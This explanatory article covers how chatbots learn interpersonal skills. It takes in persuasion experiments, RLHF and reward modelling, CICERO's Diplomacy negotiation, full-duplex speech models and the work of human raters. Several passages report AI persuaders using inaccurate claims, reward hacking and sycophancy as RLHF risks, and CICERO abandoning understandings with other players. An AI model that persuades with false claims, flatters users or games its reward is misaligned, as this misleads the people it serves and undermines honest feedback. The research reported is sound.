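# How conversational AI systems learn interpersonal skill from human feedback

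## What does it mean for a chatbot to learn an interpersonal skill?

Conversational AI systems are programs that converse with people in writing or speech. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the voice assistants in phones and speakers, and companion apps that play a character. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use these systems for facts and errands, but also for company, advice and consolation, and political campaigns reportedly use them to talk with voters. A correct answer is not enough for these other uses, because success depends on how the conversation affects the person.

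An interpersonal skill is the ability to bring about a result with another person through conversation, such as a changed belief, trust, comfort or an agreement. By this definition, a chatbot can have such a skill whether or not it understands or feels anything. It can also be skilled without being honest, for example if it persuades people with invented statistics. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked the factual claims that human and AI persuaders made and found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind.

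A chatbot learns an interpersonal skill if experience makes it better at producing the result the skill is meant to achieve, and if the improvement holds with people it has never met. We first need a way to tell whether this has happened. Some common measures record the result, while others record only whether a person liked the conversation.

### Measuring the result

Persuasion has the most settled method of measurement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between this group's average final rating and that of a control group that had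 no persuasive conversation. If the average final rating is 52 among people who talked with the persuasive model and 43 in the control group, the effect is 9 points. This holds whatever the starting ratings were, because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. Without the control group, a researcher could not separate the effect of the conversation from changes caused by asking people the same question twice.

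The 2026 experiments used a stricter control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral topic, which cancels out any effect of chatting itself. Compared with that control, ordinary members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists at a major international tournament, shifted them by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

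This measures an outcome, but participants report it themselves and might say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Asking them again later is a partial check. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months and found that the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They argue that politeness or inattention is unlikely to produce an effect that lasts this long. The figures also show that how persuasive a system appears depends on when the effect is measured.

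Measuring donations avoids the problem of self-report. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence a person, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 points. The AI system led both in how many people gave anything and in how much the givers gave. Donations and attitudes need to be measured separately because, in earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems' effects on what people thought and on what they did were uncorrelated.

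Rapport, the sense of being at ease with and understood by a conversation partner, is harder to measure. The simplest method is to ask people, and participants in the 2026 experiments rated their partner on items such as how understood they had felt and how much they had enjoyed the conversation. These ratings measure approval, and a person's rating of a specific quality can easily reflect their view of the whole conversation. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI system above the fundraisers on all 14 items about how it had persuaded them, which the researchers think may partly reflect a general sense of having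 been convinced.

Companies with a live product can observe users' behaviour instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One measure is whether the user sends another message within ten minutes of a reply. To compare two versions of the model, Meta randomly assigns users to one or the other and observes them for a week. "Engagement breadth" is the average share of the observation periods in which a user was active; if each period is a day, someone who chats on three days of the seven counts as 3/7. "Engagement depth" is the total amount of engagement, averaged over only those users who engaged at all. Depth means little without breadth, because a new version that drove away the least interested users could raise depth by removing them from the average.

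Continued conversation and return visits are better evidence than a rating because they take more effort from the user. At most, though, they show that the person wanted more. People also keep typing because the last reply missed the point, and they come back out of habit or boredom. Return visits may be the goal for a company that sells entertainment, but as measures of trust, both behaviours indicate only approval, as a rating does.

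With emotional support, whether a study measures outcome or approval depends on the wording of the question. Answers to "How supportive was that reply?" rate the reply, while answers to "How distressed are you now?", collected before and after the conversation, show how the person's distress changed. Measuring that change requires a control group, as it does for persuasion, because distress often eases by itself. If it falls from 7 to 4 on a ten-point scale among people who talked with a chatbot, and from 7 to 5 among people who spent the same time writing in a diary, only one point of the drop can be attributed to the chatbot. The timing of the question also matters, because a reply that soothes someone tonight may have no effect by next week, or may lead them to put off calling a friend.

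Negotiation, like fundraising, has a result that researchers can score in money, without asking people how they feel. If a seller would accept anything above £100 and a buyer would pay up to £150, there is £50 to divide, and a price of £120 gives the buyer £30 of it. A failed negotiation gives both sides nothing, so a fair score averages over failures as well as deals. The score doesn't show whether the other party would deal with the same negotiator again, so researchers need the measures of rapport for that.

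### The training stages

A language model goes through several stages of training before its public release. The standard example in Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the recipe OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives passages from an enormous collection, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to predict better. The resulting model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to answer anyone. When Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with other politicians, calendar entries and stray web text. A model at this stage can write a letter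 of condolence if the preceding text looks like the start of one, but given a message from a bereaved person, it may just as well continue the message as reply to it.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the text predictor to reply to messages. Trainers are people whose job is to converse with a system, act out dialogues or rewrite its answers. They supply examples that pair a message with a good response, and the model learns to copy these responses through the same next-token prediction as before. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples. The method works where somebody can write down a good answer, but its weakness is that the examples never include bad replies marked as bad.

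Next, the developer pays raters to compare two responses to the same message and pick the better one. Lambert illustrates the kind of difference they notice with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to stop overthinking and practise the slides. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run and gives permission to rest. Developers use comparisons because few people could write down a general rule that separates the two replies, yet most can choose between them in seconds. But the rater is guessing what would help someone else, so the choice shouldn't be treated as a report from the person who needed help.

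In the fourth stage, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to score any reply. For InstructGPT, the comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts. In the last stage, the chat model writes replies to another set of prompts, 31,000 for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This last stage is reinforcement learning, and the sequence from comparisons to the final update is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

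As of 2026, the leading developers run many rounds of these stages and have added reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Training for conversation still needs human judgement. A program can check the price agreed in a deal, but it has no comparable way to check whether a widow felt less alone after writing to a chatbot.

### Scoring two replies to a grieving user

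The reward model needs some way to get from "the rater chose A" to a number. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Every reply gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when the scores are equal and gets closer to 0 or 1 as the gap between them grows.

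Suppose a user writes that her father died last week. Reply A offers condolences and asks what he was like. Reply B lists the stages of grief. The reward model, partway through its training, gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) ≈ 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A about 69% of the time.

Training tries to minimize the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. The loss is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37, if the rater chose A, and −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, if the rater chose B. Training then raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected reply. That probability is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B, so the adjustment is more than twice as large in the second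 case. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, these adjustments produce scores that predict raters' choices as well as the model can.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69. A score of 1.2 therefore does not mean that a reply is good, and both replies might be poor. The score also does not indicate how much A would have eased a grieving person's distress, because nobody measured distress.

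Of every 100 raters, 31 would choose B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the formula can accommodate a noisy or unreliable judge, whose answers scatter around one underlying scale of quality. That is a fair description of disagreement about arithmetic, but some bereaved people do want the list. Lambert makes the general point that low agreement in preference data may hide real differences between users and their situations, and a single score averages them away.

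The survey also calls the learned reward a surrogate for the true one. It adds that developers train the learned reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train another model, which can lead to worse behaviour than the scores suggest. Two risks are reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

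### From scores to replies

The quickest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The chat model writes n replies to the same message, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. In their 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the model write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a reward model that predicted changes in belief picked among them. If one reply in ten is excellent, a batch of twelve contains at least one excellent reply about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9^12). The benefit depends on the chat model sometimes writing an excellent reply and the reward model scoring it above the others.

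Best-of-n doesn't change the chat model's weights. Any gain in skill comes from the reward model and the selection step, so the old behaviour returns if the developer switches those off. It also takes n replies' worth of computing to answer each message. In a related method, rejection sampling, the developer makes the gain permanent by fine-tuning the chat model on the winning replies.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights directly, and there it needs a restraint. The reward model has learned from a limited range of replies and becomes unreliable outside it. Left to chase the score, a chat model can drift into repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

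objective = average reward − β × KL(current model, starting model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over possible replies. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows quickly when the current model favours replies that the starting model would almost never have produced. The developer sets β, the strength of the penalty.

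Lambert shows that the best possible model under this objective would multiply each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. If we consider only the two condolence replies, and the starting model was equally likely to write either, the tuned model would write A 69% of the time with β = 1 and 83% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, it would write B about once in three thousand times. When the penalty is weak, then, a mild preference among raters leads the model to write the preferred reply almost every time. Because the formula scales the original probabilities, a reply that the original model would practically never write stays rare unless its score is enormous.

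The penalty delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it. Lambert regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward being maximised is a learned approximation.

Standard RLHF also treats one message and one reply as a complete episode, a limit that matters more for conversation than for most tasks. Nie and colleagues at Meta likewise used reinforcement learning to improve only the final reply, holding the earlier part of each conversation fixed. But the results that define interpersonal skill usually come at the end of a conversation, when the donor gives or the buyer signs. Scoring replies one at a time does not solve the problem of working out which turns produced those results, known as credit assignment. An awkward question, for example, may lose a little goodwill now but make an agreement possible six turns later.

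### Whose conversations the model learns from

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the way a system chooses its actions. Researchers call training data on-policy if they come from the current version of the model, and off-policy if they come from an older version, a different model or human speakers.

A transcript of a good counsellor at work is off-policy data for any chatbot. It contains excellent replies, but they belong to conversations shaped by what the counsellor said earlier. A chatbot might misread a joke in the second turn and then have to deal with an annoyed person, and the counsellor's transcripts may contain no example of how to recover from that. On-policy data come from the chatbot's own conversations, so they include its mistakes and people's reactions to them. They also keep each change to the model small, since it learns only from replies it was already somewhat likely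 to write.

On-policy data are expensive to collect because they go out of date with every model update. Nie and colleagues compromised by rebuilding part of the training set from the latest user traffic at each update. For reinforcement learning, they took the opening stretches of conversation from recent versions of the model, which they describe as near-policy.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether comparison data includes replies from the model being trained. Evidence from work on the open model Tülu 3 in late 2024 favoured including them. Lambert contrasts this with two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took every preferred reply from a large outside model and every rejected one from a small outside model. That approach is based on the idea that a clear difference in quality between the two replies matters more than which model wrote them.

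### Learning and adapting

All the training described so far happens before the user arrives, or between versions. A chatbot also adjusts during a conversation, without any change to its weights. If a user says "I don't want advice, I just want to talk about him", it will usually stop offering advice, because the model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, which now includes that request. A new conversation won't include the request unless the product has stored it and inserts it into the model's input again. Even then, the model hasn't learned in the sense of having its weights changed.

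The same mechanism lets a developer or researcher alter behaviour through written instructions alone. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual helped much less. Methods such as giving the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, or training it on personal data, added an average of 0.43 points.

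A companion app may seem more caring than it did last month because it has stored the name of a user's late father, even though its weights haven't changed. Testing whether feedback taught a chatbot something therefore requires holding its instructions and stored notes constant. This means giving the versions from before and after training the same prompt, randomly assigning new users to each, and comparing the results.

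## What can a system learn about people from text, recordings and film?

During pretraining, a chatbot's model learns from an enormous amount of human conversation before anyone rates its replies. To predict that conversation well, the model has to learn patterns in how people treat one another.

### What next-word prediction picks up

A model can learn different social patterns from different kinds of text. On an advice forum, people respond to a post about a death with condolences, then accounts of their own losses. In customer service transcripts, agents usually respond to an angry complaint with an apology and a request for the order number. The choice between "Send me the form" and "I wonder if you could send me the form" in a letter depends on the writer's relationship to the recipient, so a model that picks up on that relationship predicts the wording better. Novels and scripts show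 what people say when they are jealous, ashamed or lying, and novels often include the character's private thoughts. Manuals on persuasion name techniques, such as asking for a small favour before a large one, and explain why they are supposed to work.

This text comes from many writers, and the next word depends on what kind of person is writing. A model therefore predicts better if it can infer from a few lines whether the writer is a tired nurse or a boastful teenager. Developers later rely on this ability when they give a chatbot a role in its instructions. In *NVIDIA PersonaPlex* (2026), Roy, Raiman and colleagues describe a speech model they trained on casual talk, question answering and customer service. When they told it to be an astronaut whose reactor was melting down, it kept up the part, with fitting urgency and technical vocabulary that this training did not contain. They suspect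 that the ability comes from the text on which the underlying language model was pretrained, though its earlier training on speech might also have contributed.

Transcripts include people's replies, so a model trained on them also learns how people tend to respond to an apology, a threat or a joke. This gives it some information about what works, but the record is patchy. Someone who changes their mind while reading a forum thread may stop posting without saying so, and novelists decide whether an apology succeeds based on the plot.

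The larger problem is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people say, whether or not it helps. Suppose a woman tells her husband, "You never listen to me." In 100 such exchanges, 60 husbands reply "That's not true, I always listen", 30 reply "You're one to talk", and 10 ask "What did I miss?" Suppose only the question tends to calm things down. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. If we treat each reply as a single unit, a model that gives the three replies probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has an average loss of about 0.90. A model that gives the question 80% and the other two replies 10% each has an average loss of about 2.10. Pretraining would push the second model towards the first, because the loss doesn't depend on how the argument ended.

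The likely reply changes with the context. If the preceding text introduces the husband as a couples therapist showing his students how to handle an accusation, the question becomes much more likely. Fine-tuning and feedback can then make the question the default reply.

### CICERO and the Diplomacy logs

In 2022, Meta presented CICERO, a system that went beyond imitation in one narrow setting, the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for supply centres on a map. Each turn, they negotiate in private pairs and then all move at once. Units often need another player's support to advance, but promises are not binding, so players must win the trust of rivals who have reason to withhold it.

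For *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues took a language model with 2.7 billion weights, pretrained on internet text, and trained it further on games from webDiplomacy.net. The site supplied records of 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in all. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the state of the board, recent moves and the sender's skill rating. The site automatically removed identifying details, but *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) acknowledges a privacy concern because players' messages may include personal conversations.

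Bakhtin and colleagues point out that this training alone would teach a model to imitate the players but not to outperform them, so they made each message depend on an "intent", a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. For example, if the intent is for the sender to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model might ask Italy for support there.

To learn this link, the model needed every logged message labelled with the moves it was about. The moves that players eventually made were unreliable labels, because some messages were lies and some plans changed. The researchers trained a second model to predict moves from conversation, using only exchanges that an automatic lie detector had classified as truthful. This second model then labelled each message with the moves it predicted, as though the negotiation had ended there in agreement. On a small test of how well the labels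 matched the messages, this method scored 97%, compared with 77% for a simpler one.

During play, a planner chose the intents, and for that it had to predict the other players. Imitating the logs was too brittle, because a model could learn false connections between what people said and what they did. Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, had the opposite fault. In an earlier version of the game without conversation, a self-play program that was superhuman with two players did poorly among several humans, because its habits didn't fit what potential allies expected. CICERO's planner combined the two approaches by assuming that each player tries to maximise:

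expected game result − λ × KL(player's policy, human-imitation policy)

This restrains the policy much as the KL penalty does in RLHF, with λ in place of β. Suppose the imitation policy gives a player a 20% chance of attacking an ally, and attacking is worth 0.1 more than not attacking. With λ = 0.1 and the other players' moves held fixed, the predicted chance of an attack rises to about 40%.

CICERO used a small λ when choosing its own moves, so its conversations influenced those moves less than they influenced its predictions of what others would do. Its messages reflected the moves it intended when it wrote them, and Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as largely honest. But it recalculated its plan after every message it sent or received, so it could drop an understanding with another player if it found a better move.

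Several filters then removed bad messages. A set of 16 classifiers, trained to tell real messages from corrupted ones, caught 83% of the nonsense in a test of 362 messages. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent, but discarded 24% of all messages to do so. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and blocked those that would hurt CICERO, for example by revealing an attack. Experts preferred, 62% of the time, the messages this filter accepted to those it rejected.

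The researchers also had experts judge unfiltered messages in 126 game situations. A version that learned from conversation alone wrote messages consistent with the board 62% of the time and notably good ones 21% of the time. Adding the board and the intents raised these figures to 87% and 37%. The messages became much more useful, but the model became only slightly better at predicting what people wrote. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts those messages, fell from 8.02 to 7.70.

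CICERO played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but the opponents did not know that these games included an AI. One player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

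Negotiation turns lasted five minutes, and the researchers suspect that time pressure helped hide CICERO's mistakes. CICERO related its messages only to the current turn's moves and didn't model how they might affect a relationship over the whole game. Its intents also couldn't represent a decision to ask a question or explain itself. The league score reflects both tactics and negotiation, so it can't show how much the negotiation contributed.

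Most conversations have no map, list of legal moves or score for a planner to use. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues instead used a reward model to choose among candidate messages. The AI systems that beat debaters in their 2026 experiments argued about open political questions, which CICERO could not have discussed. The newer language models are also far larger, and greater size in itself makes them more persuasive.

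### What text leaves out

"Fine, do what you like" can be generous or furious, depending on the tone. A transcript tends to leave out both the tone and the two seconds of silence beforehand that might have made the meaning clear. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists many such signals. A long gap before an answer can carry meaning. Listening signals such as a murmured "mm-hm", which researchers call backchannels, show attention without claiming the turn. A speaker who glances away may have finished or may only be thinking, and the listener has to work out which. Laughter, gestures and facial expressions also change how people understand the words.

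Older voice assistants lose most of this because one program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads it aloud. Anything missing from the transcript never reaches the language model. "Full-duplex" models listen and speak at the same time. PersonaPlex, which builds on a model called Moshi from the research lab Kyutai, converts sound into tokens and processes the user's audio and its own in parallel. It learns to predict its own side of the conversation from both. That side includes silences, interruptions and backchannels, so the model learns their timing much as a text model learns words.

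Training such a model requires recordings with each speaker's voice on a separate track, which are scarce. Roy and colleagues used 1,217 hours of unscripted telephone conversations from the Fisher collection. They added 2,250 hours of artificial dialogues, written by language models and read aloud by a speech synthesiser. The model learned its speech patterns from the telephone calls and its ability to follow a task from the artificial dialogues. The synthetic speech covered many more situations but lacked the behavioural richness of real recordings.

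### Filming pairs of people

Learning facial expressions and gestures requires video of both people. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection that Meta built for this purpose, which has 4,065 hours of conversation from 4,284 participants. In over 95% of the interactions, both people were in the same room. In each one-hour session, a moderator led a pair through tasks lasting two to ten minutes each.

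The researchers wanted a wide range of social behaviour, so they based the conversation prompts on a psychological model with two dimensions, agency (roughly, assertiveness and independence) and communion (warmth and closeness). An arrogant person is high in agency and low in communion, while an accommodating one is the reverse. In one task, one participant described being unfairly criticised, and the other discussed it with them however felt natural. About two-thirds of the hours come from untrained participants, roughly half of them recorded with someone they already knew. The other third comes mainly from professional actors, who improvised behaviour that would rarely occur in a studio or would be unethical to provoke there, such as bullying.

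The collection has much less information about what people felt than about what they did. Participants described their own thoughts and feelings for only 1.1 hours of selected moments, and outside annotators covered 4.7 hours, about 0.1% of the total. Moderators also steered people away from political arguments, descriptions of violence and personal details, so some of the hardest real conversations are missing. All the participants were native English speakers in the United States. The researchers estimate that the recording does not match its prompt in about 10% of the interactions.

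Meta used the recordings to train models that animate an avatar, a digital figure with a face and body. Software reduces each video frame to 137 numbers for the face and head and 258 for the body and hands. In training, it mixes the recorded movement x with random noise ε:

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

This leaves out a very small constant. The mixture is pure noise when t = 0 and the recorded movement when t = 1. The model receives the mixture and both people's speech, and it learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movement. To animate an avatar, the model starts with noise and follows its predictions in 100 steps. Because it receives both voices, it can generate nods and smiles for when the avatar listens, as well as gestures for when the avatar speaks. Some versions also receive the other person's face and movements. But the training target is whatever the recorded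 person did, so training gives a distracted nod the same weight as an attentive one.

Agrawal and colleagues showed raters pairs of 20-second videos in which an avatar moved either as the real person had or as a model predicted. In the study of faces, raters preferred the real movements to those from every model, though the best model came close. In the study of bodies, they had little preference between the real movements and those from the two best models, and slightly favoured one of the models. These results are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Turning real movements into an avatar introduced jitter and other faults that sometimes counted against the real person. Also, a good listener may not do much, and in earlier studies the researchers had noticed that raters tended to prefer lively artificial behaviour to real people who weren't doing much.

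### Turn-taking and emotional tone

Tests of conversational timing have multiplied since 2025. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, which counts how often a model takes the turn. A high rate is good after the user has finished speaking but bad when the user has only paused. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes another test, in which a judge model trained on telephone calls checks whether a system speaks, pauses and gives backchannels as people do. Both tests measure whether a behaviour occurs at a plausible moment, but not whether it helps the conversation.

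In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both. Their benchmark contains 4,691 short situations, 54% of them from recordings of real conversations. It first checks whether a model acts at the right moment. If the model does, GPT-5.4 judges whether the model's later behaviour fits that action. For example, a model that waits through a pause should then use what the person added after it. The table gives the range of scores for four commercial models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Alibaba.

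| What the model should do | Right moment | Fitting behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wait while the user pauses | 89–100% | 74–96% |
| Take the turn when the user finishes | 28–41% | 79–83% |
| Give a backchannel | 0–4% | Too few cases to compare |
| Keep speaking when the user makes a brief comment | 57–73% | 39–57% |
| Resume after an interruption | 78–97% | 79–90% |

The models were much better at keeping quiet than at joining in. Across the 14 models that Dong and colleagues tested, the success rate for taking the turn was 61% when a delayed reply was appropriate and 8% when the situation called for an immediate one. The models apparently use the same delay in every situation. When a user's comment meant that a model should shorten or simplify what it was saying, the model usually kept talking, as it should, but made the right adjustment only about 5% of the time.

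More specific training can help. Raon-SpeechChat, an openly available model with a special token for backchannels, produced backchannels correctly in 31% of cases, while no other model exceeded 7%. But the right behaviour depends on the setting. Dong and colleagues found that models were worse at waiting in meetings, where people may pause for longer while developing a point. *DuplexGen* (2026) similarly argues that models trained only on conversations between humans may learn general timing without learning what people expect in a particular situation. This is hard to fix with the available data because each existing collection with turn-taking labels covers only one kind of conversation, according to *TurnBench* (2026).

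Emotional tone has received less testing. Mazumdar and colleagues used 237 clips from real video calls and had GPT-4o score the responses from 0 to 5. The people in the original calls scored 4.14 for how well their responses matched the user's emotional state, while two systems that combined the same Google speech model with different animated faces scored 3.21 and 2.60. The people scored 3.18 for appropriate, well-timed nonverbal behaviour, and the two systems scored 1.71 and 1.13. Both faces moved only in response to their own system's speech, so they could not nod or look concerned while the user was talking. GPT-4o worked from transcripts and written descriptions of the video, so subtle expressions left out of the descriptions could not affect the scores.

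Giving a model video did not make it a better conversation partner. Mazumdar and colleagues ran seven models both with and without video, and none had a higher overall score with it. Most received about one frame per second, too few to catch a brief expression. One model, Mini-Omni2, responded to 87% of the clips by describing the picture instead of talking with the person in it. In Meta's study of avatar faces, a version given video of the other person was also rated lower than a similar version given only audio.

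Newer products may have closed some of the timing gap. In November 2026, the start-up Nuance Labs released two video characters that can react while the user is still speaking. *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026) reports the company's claim that the characters' response times overlap 89% with those of human speakers in 1,785 recorded exchanges, compared with 35% for the next best system. Independent researchers have not verified these figures, which measure when the characters respond, not how well.

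### Why film is a poor substitute

Film contains plenty of anger, grief and seduction, but it is a poor record of how people manage a conversation. A screenwriter composes both sides, and each actor knows what the other will say and when. Dialogue also has to inform the audience, so characters explain things that two real people would leave unsaid. Scripts leave out most of the false starts and murmurs of ordinary talk because they would slow the scene. NVIDIA still includes Voxmovies, a collection of speech from films, in its list of training data for its VoiceChat model, alongside telephone calls, studio recordings and audiobooks.

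Production removes still more information about how people interact. An editor can lengthen a silence or use a reaction from another take, so the timing on screen may never have occurred between the two actors. The camera often shows the speaker but not the listener. The soundtrack mixes the voices with music and noise, but a full-duplex model needs each voice on its own track.

PersonaPlex provides indirect evidence that these differences matter. Its artificial dialogues were in effect scripts read aloud by a speech synthesiser, and they taught the model what to say in a customer service call but not how people sound in conversation. Good actors would be far more expressive than a synthesiser, so film may still be useful for learning how strong emotion looks and sounds. The improvised sessions in Seamless Interaction keep some of that intensity and let the actors respond freely to each other.

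### No reply to the learner

Like the counsellor's transcripts, even a perfect recording of spontaneous talk contains only responses to the people who took part. If a model in training predicts a smile where the recorded listener looked worried, the speaker in the video does not react to the smile. The loss rises because the prediction differs from the recording, even if the smile would have comforted the speaker. CICERO faced the same difficulty because its logs had no replies to its own messages. Bakhtin and colleagues also warn that a model which sends one incoherent message becomes more likely to send another, because it imitates its own earlier style.

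Dong and colleagues had the same difficulty when they built their test. They could play fixed recordings to a model to see whether it waited or took its turn, but this didn't work for interruptions, because the right moment to interrupt depends on what the model is saying. For those cases, they had a language model listen and decide when to play each prerecorded remark.

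## Who are the human trainers, and what do they do?

Some of the work that AI companies pay for is talking to the current model and judging what it writes, which gives the model responses that it can't get from recordings of people talking to each other. The rest is producing new conversations for models to copy, because the internet doesn't contain enough of the kind a developer wants. The same person may do both, working as a trainer one week and a rater the next.

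### Five kinds of task

When OpenAI built the first ChatGPT in 2022, its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. A trainer doing this kind of work might start from the scenario "A student has failed an exam and hasn't told her parents." She writes the student's first message, then the assistant's answer, and continues for perhaps ten turns. The developer uses the conversation for supervised fine-tuning. Many projects give the two roles to different people, because someone writing both sides knows what the student wants before the assistant has asked, which makes the assistant's job too easy.

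For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues at Anthropic had workers talk with a model about anything they wanted help with. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and marked which was better and by how much. The chosen reply became part of the conversation. If a worker writes that she is dreading her sister's wedding, for example, one reply might ask what worries her and the other might list topics for small talk. If she picks the question, she then has to answer it, so she finds out whether it is useful. Workers are therefore judging replies written for them, although their problems may be invented.

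A rater might read a finished transcript of 24 messages between a chatbot and a man whose hospital has cancelled his operation, then score whether he seemed calmer at the end. The score covers the whole conversation but doesn't identify which messages helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. The rater also has to infer the man's mood from what he typed.

Trainers sometimes rewrite a poor reply. Suppose a man says he has lost his job after twelve years, and the model replies, "I understand this can be difficult. Here are seven tips for updating your CV." A trainer might change this to "Twelve years is a long time. Do you want to talk about what happened, or start on what comes next?" The developer can use the new version both as an example for the model to copy and as the preferred reply in a comparison with the old one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how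 Meta ranked the edited reply first, the reply the trainer had originally chosen second, and the rejected reply last. Rewriting takes much longer than choosing between replies, and it requires writing skill.

**Scoring against a guideline.** In this task the worker applies the developer's preferences instead of their own. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and rating the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractor reads an anonymised excerpt and a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, writes down what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores each from one to seven. According to the internal documents, replies should be less sycophantic, use fewer emojis and less "AI-speak", and sound more restrained and professional.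 ChatGPT should also avoid presenting itself as human-like. By these standards, a reply to news of a break-up that opens with "I'm absolutely heartbroken for you" and three emojis should lose marks, even if the rater and the user like it.

Some projects break the guideline into a checklist for each message. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* quotes an account of hundreds of people writing prompts, ideal responses and detailed lists of criteria that define those responses. For the break-up message, one criterion might be that the reply asks a question before giving advice. A checklist can be used to score any number of new replies, whereas a comparison covers only the two the rater saw.

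### The datasets that taught earlier systems

People often scripted chatbots' manners by hand before chatbots learned them from data on this scale. *The Programming Era* (2023) describes the conversation designers behind voice assistants such as Alexa, who included novelists, playwrights, actors and comedians as well as linguists and software developers. Academic researchers, who had smaller budgets, paid members of the public to hold conversations for a model to imitate.

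EmpatheticDialogues is the best-known collection of this sort. Rashkin, Smith, Li and colleagues recruited 810 online workers to produce its 24,850 conversations for *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2019). One worker received an emotion, such as pride or jealousy, and described a situation in which they had felt it. They then talked about it with a second worker, who saw neither the emotion nor the description and had to infer them from the conversation. Raters judged models fine-tuned on these conversations to be more empathetic than the same models without the fine-tuning. But most of the conversations have only about four messages, so a model can learn from them how to react to bad news but not what to do next.

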